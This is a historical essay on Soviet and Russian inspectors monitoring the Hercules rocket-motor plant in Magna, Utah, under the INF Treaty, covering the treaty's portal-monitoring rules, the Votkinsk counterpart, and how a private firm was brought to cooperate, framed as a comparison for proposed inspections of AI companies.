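# Soviet and Russian inspectors at the Hercules rocket plant in Utah, 1988–2001, and what the case shows about foreign inspectors at private AI firms

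## The missile ban and the factories it covered

From July 1988 to May 2001, Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived in Utah and watched the exits of a rocket-motor plant owned by Hercules, a private American company. The team could number up to 30. An American team of the same size watched a missile plant at Votkinsk, a Soviet city near the Ural Mountains. Both teams worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy a whole class of missiles and not to build them again. Checking that neither country was building new ones meant watching factories. The two governments used a method called continuous portal monitoring, in which inspectors live near a plant and watch its exits and fence around the clock but may not go inside.

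Joseph Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, calls the Utah site the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever watched continuously. Several proposals made since 2023 would put foreign inspectors at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies, like Hercules, are private, and they guard secrets that a foreign government would like to have, so the thirteen years of inspections in Utah are an obvious comparison.

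### What the treaty banned

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It took effect on 1 June 1988, when they exchanged the ratification papers in Moscow. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, both ballistic missiles (which a rocket launches upward and which then coast to the target) and cruise missiles (which fly there on wings). A clarification of spring 1988, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* summarises, specified that the ban covered every missile that met the definition, whether its warhead was nuclear, conventional or of any other type.

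Each side had 18 months to destroy its missiles at the shorter end of that range and three years to destroy the rest. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997). The ban had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew in August 2019, but the right to send inspectors expired after 13 years.

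Two of the banned missiles, the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II, are relevant to the factories. The SS-20 was a ballistic missile that travelled by road and carried three warheads. From 1977 the Soviet Union stationed it within range of all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a double decision to negotiate and, if that failed, to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, with one warhead each, and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and returned in January 1985. In July 1987 they accepted the "zero option" that the United States had proposed in 1981, under which neither side would keep any such missiles.

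Submarine-launched missiles and intercontinental missiles with ranges above 5,500 km stayed legal, so a factory that had made a banned missile could go on making legal ones. Closing the factories would have been simple to verify, but neither government had agreed to that, and both had other missiles to build.

The treaty still barred both sides from making new missiles of the banned class, or stages or launchers for them. The analysis in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), the package sent to the Senate for approval, defined "produce" as any industrial activity that involved building even one such item, and it ruled out making them for other countries. Making a single new Pershing stage would have been a violation, even without a warhead.

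### Stages, motors and canisters

A long-range missile is a stack of sections called stages. When the lowest stage burns out, it drops away and the next one lights, so the missile does not carry empty casing all the way. In a solid-fuel missile like the Pershing II or the SS-20, most of a stage is its rocket motor, a tube packed with propellant that workers mix in batches, pour in and leave to harden. The motor burns once, until the propellant is gone, and nobody can throttle or refuel it.

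Much of a rocket motor's engineering is hidden inside the tube, in the chemistry of the propellant and the construction of the case. Hercules had made its name with cases wound from graphite fibre, which were lighter and so let a rocket carry more. *Hercules Booming Company Celebrates 75th Year* (1988), in Salt Lake City's Deseret News, compared the shell to a giant ball of yarn. An inspector who only wants to know whether a motor belongs to a banned missile needs none of this and can rely largely on its length and diameter, which can be measured from the outside. Both sides could tolerate the arrangement in large part because inspectors did not need to know much of what a rival would have liked to know.

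Pershing II stages left the factory separately, while the SS-20 left whole, in a sealed launch canister that was both its packaging and the tube it was fired from. The negotiators wrote a counting rule for each case. If a missile moved in separate stages, the longest stage counted as one complete missile. If it moved in a canister, the canister counted as one complete missile unless its owner could prove to the other side's satisfaction that it held something else. This still left a practical difficulty for inspectors at a factory gate, because a closed canister looks the same whatever is in it.

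### What satellites could check, and what needed people on the ground

Until the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's promises about nuclear weapons mostly from a distance, using what diplomats call "national technical means". These are instruments that a country can operate without the other's permission, above all reconnaissance satellites. The INF Treaty kept them. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and to limit concealment. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the roofs of certain missile garages on short notice, up to six times a year, so that American satellites could see inside. The garages held SS-25s, intercontinental missiles that the treaty allowed, and the Americans worried that banned SS-20s might be parked among them.

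Satellites are good at monitoring large things outdoors, like bases, launchers and test flights. According to the White House analysis, neither side could adequately flight-test a secretly built missile without being caught, and without realistic tests its generals would not trust the weapon much. That reasoning is sound, but it applies best to new designs. The Soviet Union had already tested and deployed the SS-20, so a few more copies would have needed little testing. That left the factory as the place to detect them, but satellites could not see inside it. A satellite could photograph a railcar leaving Votkinsk, but analysts in Washington would still not know which missile was inside.

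Inspectors could find that out, at least at the site where they were stationed. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspections, explained in an interview that Harahan reproduces that inspectors went to specific sites for specific information and came back with more confidence about those sites. He said it was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". Inspectors at a gate in Votkinsk could not rule out a second assembly line in another city. The United States still depended on satellites and spies for that, and neither inspections nor intelligence would have been enough alone.

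Most inspections under the treaty were short visits. American teams could go to 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams to 31 in Western Europe and the United States. A team counting missiles could stay 24 hours, plus eight more if the hosts agreed. Only the two factories could have resident inspectors, for at least three years and at most thirteen.

The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years before it got any. Soviet governments had long regarded the idea as legalized spying. They also had more secrecy to lose, because much about American weapons was public through congressional hearings and the trade press, while the Soviet Union closed whole cities to foreigners. A formally equal exchange of visits would therefore have taught the Americans more than the Soviets.

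Soviet resistance to inspection gave way slowly. A 1983 press report, *Soviets open new base for SS20 missile*, described Moscow's decision to let the International Atomic Energy Agency into its civilian nuclear facilities as a first concession to the strict monitoring that Western states favoured. In September 1986 the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 states that let teams of four officers observe large military exercises, with no right of refusal. Only five of these inspections took place in 1987, the first full year, and they covered troops in the field, not missile factories.

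### Hercules and its Plant No. 1

Hercules began in 1913 as the Hercules Powder Company, and its Utah site, the Bacchus Works, first made dynamite for mines in the American West. The company moved into rockets with the space age and set up an aerospace division in 1978. By October 1988 it had its headquarters in Delaware, about 4,000 workers in Utah and a sideline in graphite for tennis rackets and skis. The Bacchus Works had several rocket-motor plants at Magna, a town of 22,000 people some 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. Plant No. 1, which covered 185 acres, made motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987. Production stopped six months before the treaty was signed and a year before it took effect.

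Pershing had been only one line of business. The list of motors that Deseret News gave for the company's previous 20 years also included:

- the Trident, a submarine missile, for the Navy
- the MX, a large intercontinental missile, for the Air Force
- a small intercontinental missile, still in development, also for the Air Force
- the Delta 2, a rocket that launches satellites.

Hercules had also received a contract for the boosters of the Titan IV, the rocket that put military satellites into orbit, with Martin Marietta as the prime contractor and the Air Force as the final customer. The newspaper's list covers Hercules as a whole and does not show which motors went through Plant No. 1 after Pershing work stopped. The Titan boosters, at least, were made elsewhere. Deseret News' *Hercules Fuels Initial Titan IV Segment* (1989) describes the company casting the first segment, with about 300,000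 pounds of propellant, at a new complex, the West Bacchus Works.

In April 1988 the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the Air Force was cutting Hercules's share of the development work on a new missile by $72 million, leaving $169.7 million. Lockheed was building the Trident II for the Navy, and Aviation Week (1988) attributed its second stage to Morton Thiokol and Hercules. Northrop Grumman still casts Trident II motors at Bacchus, according to Seapower, a magazine on naval affairs. The secrets on the site in 1988 therefore included details of weapons aimed at the inspectors' own country that would be in service for decades.

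Hercules owned the Magna plant but took no part in the negotiations and was not a party to the treaty. The treaty calls the government that sends inspectors the inspecting party and the government that receives them the inspected party. At Magna these were the Soviet Union and the United States.

### Votkinsk

Like Hercules, the Soviet plant kept operating, but the two had little else in common. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant was a state enterprise under the Ministry of Defence Industry. It was about 15 km outside Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people roughly 1,000 km from Moscow. Foreigners had no access to the plant before the inspections, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

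Hercules made motors and shipped them for others to build into missiles, while Votkinsk did the final assembly. Votkinsk had assembled three of the missiles that the treaty banned: the SS-20 and the shorter-range SS-12 and SS-23. It was still producing the SS-25, which left the plant in its canister on special railcars. Because the SS-25's first stage looked much like the SS-20's from the outside, the Americans wanted a permanent post at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union received one at Magna in return.

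The two sites were paired more for diplomatic reasons than because they were alike. A banned missile could plausibly have left the Votkinsk factory disguised as a legal one, whereas the Pershing line at Magna had already shut down. The Soviet government also owned the plant it was opening, and the plant's managers took orders from a ministry, while the American government had to open a plant that belonged to Hercules, a private company.

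### The On-Site Inspection Agency

In December 1987 no part of the American government was responsible for carrying out inspections like these. On 15 January 1988 Reagan directed the Defense Department to create an agency for them, and the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) was formally established eleven days later. Lajoie, who spoke Russian and had been the Army's attaché in Moscow, became its first director on 1 February. The first staff, about 40 people, arrived a week later and worked from temporary offices at Buzzard Point in Washington. Early estimates were that the agency would grow to as many as 400 people, with a budget of more than $120 million a year.

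Its charter gave it two duties. It ran the American inspections in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and it supplied escorts for the Soviet inspections of American sites. Escorts were people appointed by the inspected party to meet the inspectors, accompany them and certify their measurements. Many people did both jobs. Willford notes that the agency's Russian linguists translated for American teams in the Soviet Union and escorted Soviet teams in the United States. The early officers included men who had served in Pershing II battalions and so knew the American missile well.

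The escorts were both hosts and guards. The director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation chose one of Lajoie's three deputies, who was responsible for counterintelligence. The State Department nominated another, for international negotiations, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supplied the third.

The double duty affected the agency most at the two factories, where it could expect the Soviets to deny its team anything it denied theirs. In February 1988 Lajoie set up a separate directorate for portal monitoring under two colonels, Douglas Englund of the Army and George Connell of the Marine Corps. They had to organise the escorts at Magna, in Utah, and lead the inspectors at Votkinsk, in the Urals.

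## 1986–1987: What the treaty let resident inspectors do

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the rules that Englund and Connell had to put into practice between the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 and the treaty's signing in December 1987. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev were still discussing a ceiling that would have let each side keep enough missiles to carry 100 warheads, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union also accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle, according to the historical introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987). The two sides had not yet settled what that would mean for any particular factory.

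### Washington asks for more, then for less

In March 1987 the United States proposed a draft treaty and a plan for verifying it. The plan would have stationed Soviet inspectors at American missile factories and American inspectors at Soviet ones, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Proposes Permanent Monitoring of Missile Sites*. Inspectors could also have visited suspect sites. Resident inspectors could have helped hold each side to its ceiling of 100 warheads by watching missiles leave the factory.

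The National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, calls this the "any time and place" proposal. The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting it. The documents show that Soviet negotiators were willing to go further than the United States on verification.

Time magazine reported that hard-liners in Washington had seen strict inspections as a way to make the Soviets reject the whole agreement. Once it seemed the Soviets might accept, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group, told the magazine that nobody had thought seriously about Soviet inspectors using the same rights at American facilities.

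In August 1987 Reagan approved a new proposal that dropped the demand for continuous inspection of missile production, assembly and maintenance plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspect sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported the State Department's explanation that the two sides were by then negotiating a total ban, which is easier to police than a limit because any missile is a violation and nobody has to keep count.

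That reason is sound but incomplete. The CIA's deputy director gave senators considering the treaty another in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*. The deputy director said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of a guarantee that the Soviets were not hiding a missile somewhere, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was not in the American interest.

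Washington did seek wider rights, and it gave them up at least partly to keep Soviet inspectors out of American sites. The evidence that it was protecting companies is weaker. The objectors whom Time identified worked for security agencies and allied governments, and Mendelsohn was talking about American facilities in general. Reagan's message to the Senate, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, said the design of the short-notice inspections also protected "other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities". Private contractors owned many of the defence plants, so firms like Hercules benefited from the decision, but I don't think this evidence shows that their interests caused it.

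### A legal missile that looked like a banned one

The demand for resident inspectors returned within three months, but only for one factory. A total ban is simple to check only if nothing legal resembles the banned object, and Soviet negotiators had said they would keep making the SS-25, which resembled a banned missile, at Votkinsk.

Besides having similar first stages, the SS-20 and SS-25 had canisters of similar size and weight and left the plant in similar railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two. The second stage was 3.07 m long in the SS-25 and 2.87 m in the SS-20, so inspectors would have to find a 20 cm difference inside a sealed tube more than 19 m long.

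The treaty's data list the SS-20's second stage at 4.60 m, not 2.87 m. The two figures probably measure different things. A listed length could include the structure that joins one stage to the next, as the two governments noted in May 1988 for the SS-12 missile. The treaty's data do not resolve this, because they cover only banned missiles and so give no length for the SS-25.

Article VI let each side build a permitted missile with one stage that resembled a stage of a banned intermediate-range missile, provided that the two stages were not interchangeable and that side built no other look-alike stage. A canister holding one SS-20-like stage was therefore legal, but a canister holding two was a violation.

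Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed letting American inspectors weigh and measure the railcars and use nondestructive imaging to see the length and diameter of the missile inside. The choice of imaging machine later caused a dispute over X-rays. The treaty also gave inspectors the right to have canisters of their choice opened eight times a year.

Eight openings a year make a modest deterrent on their own. Suppose 50 canisters left the plant in a year. If one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 16 per cent chance of finding it. If five did, the chance of finding at least one would be about 60 per cent. A government that wanted a militarily useful number of secret missiles would have had to run that risk every year and also get each canister past the imaging equipment.

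### The offer of an American plant

By 18 November 1987, the Soviets appeared to have moved far towards accepting American inspectors at one or more missile plants, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection*. American officials expected to offer cruise missile plants in Southern California for inspection and spoke of a term of perhaps ten years.

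The two sides settled the matter in the last minutes of their session on 24 November. The United States offered to let Soviet inspectors watch an American ballistic missile plant in return for access to Votkinsk. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987), and he claimed that the Soviets gave in when they found otherwise. This is only the American account, given the same day. The August retreat had given Moscow reason to doubt that Washington would open its own plants. The account fits less well with the National Security Archive's description of Soviet negotiators as ready to go further than the Americans, though the Kremlin could have been willing in general and still reluctant about one missile plant.

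Secretary of State George Shultz refused to name the American plants until the government had notified the companies and the members of Congress from the states concerned. A newspaper guessed that a Martin Marietta plant in Orlando, Florida, was involved, and printed a correction the next day. The government had therefore made the agreement before formally telling the companies that their plants were included.

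### Why the gate was in Utah

Paragraph 6 of Article XI gives two alternative bases for the right to continuous portal monitoring. Under the first, a government could monitor the portals of any plant where the other side did the final assembly of a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage resembling one from a banned solid-fuel missile. Votkinsk met that description, and the United States had no such plant.

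The first alternative alone would have given the Americans a post in the Urals and the Soviets none. The second gave the Soviets a post too, by requiring a government without a plant covered by the first to open the portals of "an agreed former missile production facility" that had made banned ballistic missiles. The treaty names Votkinsk under the first alternative and Hercules Plant No. 1 under the second.

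The official history gives two versions of who picked Magna. The chapter on the monitoring credits the United States, which designated the plant "for reasons of reciprocity". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, which comes from the same chapter's account of the planning, credits the Soviet Union. The treaty's word "agreed" is consistent with both, since one government may have proposed the plant and the other accepted it.

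On a plain reading, the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant at Marshall, Texas, also fitted the second alternative. The treaty's data list it as a production site for the Pershing IA, an older missile that the treaty also banned. Neither account gives a reason for choosing a private company's plant over the Army's.

### Thirteen years, or fewer

The right began on 1 July 1988, 30 days after the treaty took effect, and ran for 13 years from the day of entry into force. Each government had to make sure the other could set up a permanent monitoring system within six months.

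Under the same paragraph, the monitoring could end early. If, after the second year, neither side did the relevant kind of final assembly for 12 months in a row, both would lose the right to monitor the other's plant until either side started again. The earliest the monitoring could end was therefore the middle of 1991.

Since the United States was not assembling such a missile, the clause let Soviet inspectors stay in Utah as long as the Soviet Union kept assembling the SS-25 at Votkinsk. Hercules could not shorten the term, even by ending all rocket motor production at Magna.

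### The fence and the portal

The detailed rules are in Section IX of the Inspection Protocol, an annex with the same legal force as the treaty. The inspected party had to keep an agreed perimeter around the plant and designate one portal, with no more than one road and one rail line, at most 50 m apart. Every vehicle that could hold a banned intermediate-range missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave through this portal. The plant could have at most two other exits, and the inspecting party could fit them with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency, and only after the inspected party had told the inspectors.

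The resident inspectors could patrol the fence and stand at the exits, but Article XI did not let them into the plant. The protocol placed their buildings outside the perimeter. Inspectors on the treaty's short visits could not go inside either, because Article XI excludes missile production plants from those visits.

At least two members of each team had to speak the host country's language. A team of thirty working 40-hour weeks could keep only about seven people on duty around the clock, counting the interpreters and the time the team leader spent on office work.

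Outside the fence the inspecting party could put up three buildings for its headquarters and data centre, with a combined floor area of no more than 150 square metres, and one storehouse of up to 500 square metres. Its permitted equipment included:

- scales, vehicle sensors and surveillance systems
- devices to measure vehicles, and to measure stages inside their containers
- imaging equipment that did no damage to the contents
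- a main and a back-up power supply
- data authentication devices, which let inspectors check that nobody has altered a sensor's readings.

The inspected party could not obstruct any of this, but it could examine whatever the inspectors brought into the country. Escorts checked each shipment at the airport in the inspectors' presence and could impound anything unrelated to the treaty's inspections.

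The inspecting party paid for nearly everything a resident team needed, including medical care and the meals, lodging and transport that the host supplied on short visits. It also paid for the electricity, water, heating, concrete, timber and site preparation that the host had to provide on request.

### What was big enough to count

Section IX bases the size test at each portal on the host's own banned missiles, so the test was far stricter in Utah than in the Urals. Under the treaty's counting rule, the reference size at Magna was that of the Pershing II's longest stage. At Votkinsk it was that of the SS-20's canister, and in May 1988 the United States agreed not to inspect anything smaller there. In return, the Soviet Union promised that nothing between the size of a bare SS-20 and that of its canister would leave the plant.

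| Object | Length | Diameter | Weight | Large enough to inspect at that portal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II first stage, Magna | 3.68 m | 1.02 m | 4.15 t | Yes |
| Pershing II second stage, Magna | 2.47 m | 1.02 m | 2.63 t | No |
| SS-20 in its canister, Votkinsk | 19.32 m | 2.14 m | 42.70 t | Yes |
| SS-12 longer stage, Votkinsk | 5.37 m | 1.01 m | 4.64 t | No |
| SS-23 stage, Votkinsk | 4.56 m | 0.97 m | 3.99 t | No |

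The last two rows show a gap in the portal rules. The treaty banned the SS-12 and SS-23, and Votkinsk had assembled both, but the rules covered only intermediate-range missiles, those with ranges above 1,000 km. A new SS-23 could have left the plant on a truck that the Americans had no right to open. To detect it, the United States would have had to rely on satellites, other intelligence and short visits to the bases and depots where the missile might turn up later.

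### A truck leaves Plant No. 1

The Soviet inspectors at Magna had to decide how to handle each vehicle that came to the portal. The figures in this example come from the original treaty; the two governments changed the length threshold in December 1989.

First, before the truck arrives, the United States must declare to the inspectors any load large and heavy enough to be a Pershing II first stage, and state whether the load contains a missile or stage of at least that size and weight. The United States makes the declaration because it is the inspected party, although in practice only Hercules would know what its staff had loaded.

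The Soviet inspectors could weigh and measure a vehicle at the portal, provided they kept the delay short. They could look inside only if it was heavy enough and could hold an object 3.68 m long. A van with a load space 2.5 m long would be too short, and a 12 m trailer carrying a tonne of graphite fibre would be long enough but too light, so the inspectors would have to let both go unopened. The Americans did not have to prove anything at this stage, because the inspectors first needed measurements that justified a closer look.

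**The truck is large, but the Americans declare that it holds no stage.** The trailer now carries ten tonnes, and the inspectors may look inside. If they see only drums a metre high, the inspection ends, because none of them could hold a Pershing stage. If they see a crate 4.5 m long and 1.3 m wide, the United States must demonstrate that the crate is not a Pershing stage and does not contain one.

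Section IX does not prescribe how to show that a crate holds no missile stage. The protocol's rules for short visits to former missile bases suggest methods for a similar problem, such as partly removing a cover, measuring the object or weighing it. The choice of method matters to a company with secrets. If the crate weighs two tonnes, a scale is enough to show that it holds no 4.15-tonne stage, and Hercules need not open it.

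**The Americans declare that the truck holds a stage.** It might carry a motor for a legal missile, 5 m long and 1.3 m in diameter, in a shipping container. The inspectors may weigh and measure the container and make an image of its contents, but they must keep their equipment outside it and leave the motor undamaged. They take the measurements themselves while an escort watches and certifies the results.

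Eight times a year, the inspectors may also have the cover opened and measure the stage's length and diameter without removing it from its container. A motor of 5 m by 1.3 m is not a Pershing II first stage, so the truck may leave. A motor of 3.68 m by 1.02 m would be evidence that the United States was making a banned missile. In this case the Americans have already acknowledged that the truck is carrying a large motor, so the inspectors' own measurements decide whether it is a banned one.

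Imaging was the right in Section IX most likely to reveal a rocket motor's secrets, because an image of the inside of the container might show more than the motor's dimensions. On paper, the Soviet team had the same right to imaging equipment in Utah as the Americans had at Votkinsk.

Section IX does not say what happens if inspectors still have doubts about a truck's contents. Under the protocol's general rules, they could ask the escort for an explanation. If a question about an object remained, the host had to photograph the object at their request, and the inspection report included the question and the photographs.

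### The inspectors as people

Each government gave the other a list of up to 200 of its own citizens as proposed resident inspectors. According to the protocol text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the host had 20 days to reject anyone on the list and did not have to give a reason. Anyone it did not reject was accepted. For the short visits, the host had to agree to each name.

Expelling an inspector was nearly as simple. If the host decided that an inspector had broken the inspection rules or had ever committed a crime on its territory, the other government had to strike the name from its list and immediately remove the person from the country. The host decided alone, without a hearing or an appeal. The main restraint on the United States was that the Soviets could do the same to an American at Votkinsk.

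An annex to the protocol gave inspectors much of the protection that diplomats have under the Vienna Convention of 1961. The host country could not arrest them, search their living quarters or read their papers, and its courts had no criminal jurisdiction over them and very little civil jurisdiction. Their immunity for official acts continued after they went home. If a Soviet inspector had stolen a Hercules design, the company would have had almost no remedy in court unless Moscow waived the immunity. The U.S. government could have expelled the inspector and, under the annex, asked for consultations about the abuse.

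The confidentiality rule barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without the permission of the inspecting party, which for the team in Utah was the Soviet Union. It kept an inspector from talking to a newspaper but did not limit what he could report to Moscow. The limits on access protected Hercules instead, since the inspectors stayed outside the plant and could open only certain loads.

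The host also controlled the inspectors' daily life. Escorts could accompany them wherever they went. Inspectors could travel up to 50 km from the plant, which in Utah was far enough to reach Salt Lake City, but only for leisure and with an escort's permission. The treaty let them telephone their embassy at any time and barred them from doing business for personal profit.

The protocol gave the plant's owner a role only in the escort, which had to include representatives of the inspected facility. Hercules employees could therefore stand beside the Soviet inspectors at the portal, but they did so as part of the American government's escort. The company had no separate right to object to an inspection.

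### Reports and disagreements

Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader gave the escorts a written report in English and Russian. It stated how many vehicles had left with a declared missile or stage of at least the threshold size, and it included the inspectors' measurements of the containers and of any stage they had viewed. The host could add comments. The team leader and an escort signed the report, and each government kept a copy. The protocol required the report to be factual, which kept accusations of cheating out of a document that both sides had to sign.

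Either government could bring an accusation or question about compliance to the Special Verification Commission. The commission could also agree on changes to the inspection procedures without amending the treaty, which would have required a new Senate vote. The two governments soon used this power in a memorandum of 21 December 1989, which refined and codified the procedures for both portals, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

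## January to June 1988: Opening a private plant to Soviet inspectors

The treaty and its protocol imposed duties only on governments. Hercules owned the plant inside the perimeter at Magna and made the products shipped from it, but the company had signed neither document. If it had locked the gate on 1 July 1988, the Soviet Union could have protested to Washington but would have had no claim against the company.

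According to *Individual Responsibility Under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law*, an article in the Minnesota Law Review, a country is normally responsible for making individuals under its jurisdiction obey a treaty. The United States therefore had to find its own way to secure the plant's cooperation. The Senate's approval of the treaty helped, because the Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land". But American courts apply a treaty directly to private parties only when its terms are meant to take effect without further legislation, and the INF Treaty placed its duties on the two governments. A treaty also cannot override the Constitution, which limits what the government may do to a private company.

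The chapter of the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists cites no law, contract clause or signed agreement under which Hercules let the inspectors in. The best evidence of the basis for their access is what the government and the company did in the months before they arrived.

### Getting the plant ready

Neither country had ever put a weapons plant under round-the-clock foreign inspection, so the planners had no precedent. On 4 and 5 February 1988, one of OSIA's deputy directors and two American diplomats visited Votkinsk. Two weeks later, three Soviet officials came to Utah, among them Vladimir Sadovnikov, general director of the Votkinsk Production Association. They discussed site preparation and access to medical care. The Federation of American Scientists lists the Americans who met them as another OSIA deputy director, an Air Force colonel and a State Department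 official. Its account mentions nobody from Hercules, although the Soviet delegation included the head of a plant.

In April Colonel Connell took a second Soviet delegation to the Hercules plant, and then to Albuquerque, New Mexico, to examine a full-scale model of the scanning equipment the Americans wanted to use at Votkinsk. An American group toured Votkinsk two weeks later. Between March and May the two governments also held week-long technical talks in Washington, Moscow and Vienna, and discussed the portals at length each time.

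Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski of the Navy ran OSIA's detachment at Magna. He worked with Hercules to start building a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the plant's 185 acres. The United States also built the single portal road that the treaty required. Sending every large load out by one road was a burden for a factory with 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles going in and out each week.

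By 1 June, when the treaty took effect, the site was nearly finished. The Soviet Union had approved temporary housing for its inspectors in a Salt Lake City apartment complex and planned to put up one prefabricated building at the portal, although the treaty allowed three. The Americans had given the Soviets diagrams of the perimeter and the portal roads, and photographs of the types of vehicles that would leave the plant. The photographs revealed a little about the company's business, but they made it less likely that an inspector would hold up an ordinary delivery truck because he did not recognise it.

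Szatkowski's small staff included technical managers, contract specialists and security people, and plant security was one of their main worries. All Hercules employees and senior managers took training on the treaty and security precautions. The fence could keep inspectors away from the production buildings, but employees might still talk too freely to Soviet officers who would be at the gate for months.

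Hercules was unhappy at first. On 1 June the Washington Post ran a report headlined "Missile Maker Unhappy That Russians Are Coming". About three weeks later Lajoie flew to Utah for a final review and praised the company for its "cooperation" after what the official history calls a difficult start. The history does not explain the difficulty, but Hercules had plenty to object to. The two governments had settled the plan before Washington formally notified the companies involved, and Hercules then had about seven months to prepare a plant full of military secrets for a resident Soviet team.

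### The company's people among the escorts

Lajoie told the local press that American escorts would always accompany the Soviet inspectors, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". The protocol required some of those escorts to come from the plant. The government needed them because company staff knew how to handle a loaded rocket motor safely and which parts of a shipment a competitor or a foreign engineer would most like to see. They could warn the senior escort before anyone lifted a cover and suggest a way of measuring that showed less, but the government made the decision.

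General Dynamics, another defence contractor, played a similar role when it received short Soviet inspections from July 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reports that Defense Department officials telephoned the company at 3:30 one morning to set its first inspection in motion. The company served the inspectors charcoal-broiled swordfish and left American newspapers in their sleeping quarters, but turned down their request for vodka. Roos, who looked after the visitors for the company, believed that word of the good treatment had reached the Soviet Union and set the tone for inspections in both countries. That is only his impression, but it points to a reason contractors shared with the government for treating inspectors well. American inspectors were about to spend years as guests of the Soviet Union, and a contractor that treated Soviet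 visitors badly could make the Americans' lives harder.

### Who paid

The treaty required the government that sent a resident team to pay most of the team's costs. The two inspection agencies agreed that the host would build permanent housing and the inspecting party would pay for it. The Soviet team chose a site at West Jordan, about eight miles from Magna. The complex cost $1.6 million, or roughly $53,000 for each of the 30 inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

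The inspected party was responsible for the perimeter and the portal, so the American side had to pay for the fence and the road. The official history gives neither the price nor the name of the payer. It records that the United States built the road and that Szatkowski later held the contracts for the Soviet warehouse and for paving the inspection area, which suggests that the government paid for the fence too. It is less clear who paid for the hours that Hercules employees spent in training, escorting inspectors and waiting at the gate. A firm with cost-reimbursement government contracts can often charge such expenses to them as overhead, in which case the taxpayer would have paid indirectly.

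### What secured the company's cooperation

The government could have relied on consent, a contract, a statute or payment. Consent is the most likely basis, mainly because of the dates. The Soviet delegations came to Utah in February and April, and work on the fence began before the treaty took effect on 1 June. Until then the treaty did not require the United States, let alone Hercules, to open anything, so the company must have allowed the early visits and the building work for some other reason. Lajoie also thanked Hercules for its cooperation, which makes more sense if the company had some choice.

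Hercules could legally have refused, but refusing a major customer might have been very expensive. The Air Force and the Navy were buying its motors for the MX, the Trident and other programmes, and that business was worth far more than the inconvenience of an inspection post.

Hercules's contracts may also have formally obliged it to admit inspectors, but such terms were probably not standard in 1988. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton et al., 1992), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency about a later treaty, concluded that the government could probably require contractors to waive their constitutional rights against inspection as a condition of a contract, if the waiver was rationally related to the government's interest. The study was still recommending that the government start requiring such waivers. Any contract that Hercules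 signed before the deal of November 1987 would also have needed an amendment, which would again have required the company's agreement.

A special statute is the least likely legal basis for opening the plant. Congress passed one for chemical inspections in the 1990s, but the official history mentions none for Magna. Szatkowski's staff included contract specialists, so some money was paid, though they may have dealt only with builders.

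If the inspections rested on the owner's consent, that was a weak basis for a right that could last 13 years, because the owner could change its mind or sell the plant to a company that might never have agreed. The United States was relying on Hercules, or any later owner, to keep wanting defence work. This also gave Hercules some power, because if it had refused entry to the Soviet inspectors, the Soviet Union could have refused entry to the American inspectors at Votkinsk.

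### Whether watching a gate is a search

Without Hercules's consent, the government would have had to win a constitutional argument. The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable government searches and usually requires a warrant, a judge's written permission based on evidence. Hercules, as a private owner, could have objected on those grounds. Soviet inspectors at the Army's Longhorn plant in Texas would not have raised this problem, because the amendment does not protect the government from its own searches.

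The amendment restrains only the American government, but Stockton and his co-authors advised that courts would treat treaty inspections by a foreign or international body as actions of the United States. The same reasoning fits Magna, where the United States had invited the inspectors and American officers would accompany them and certify their measurements.

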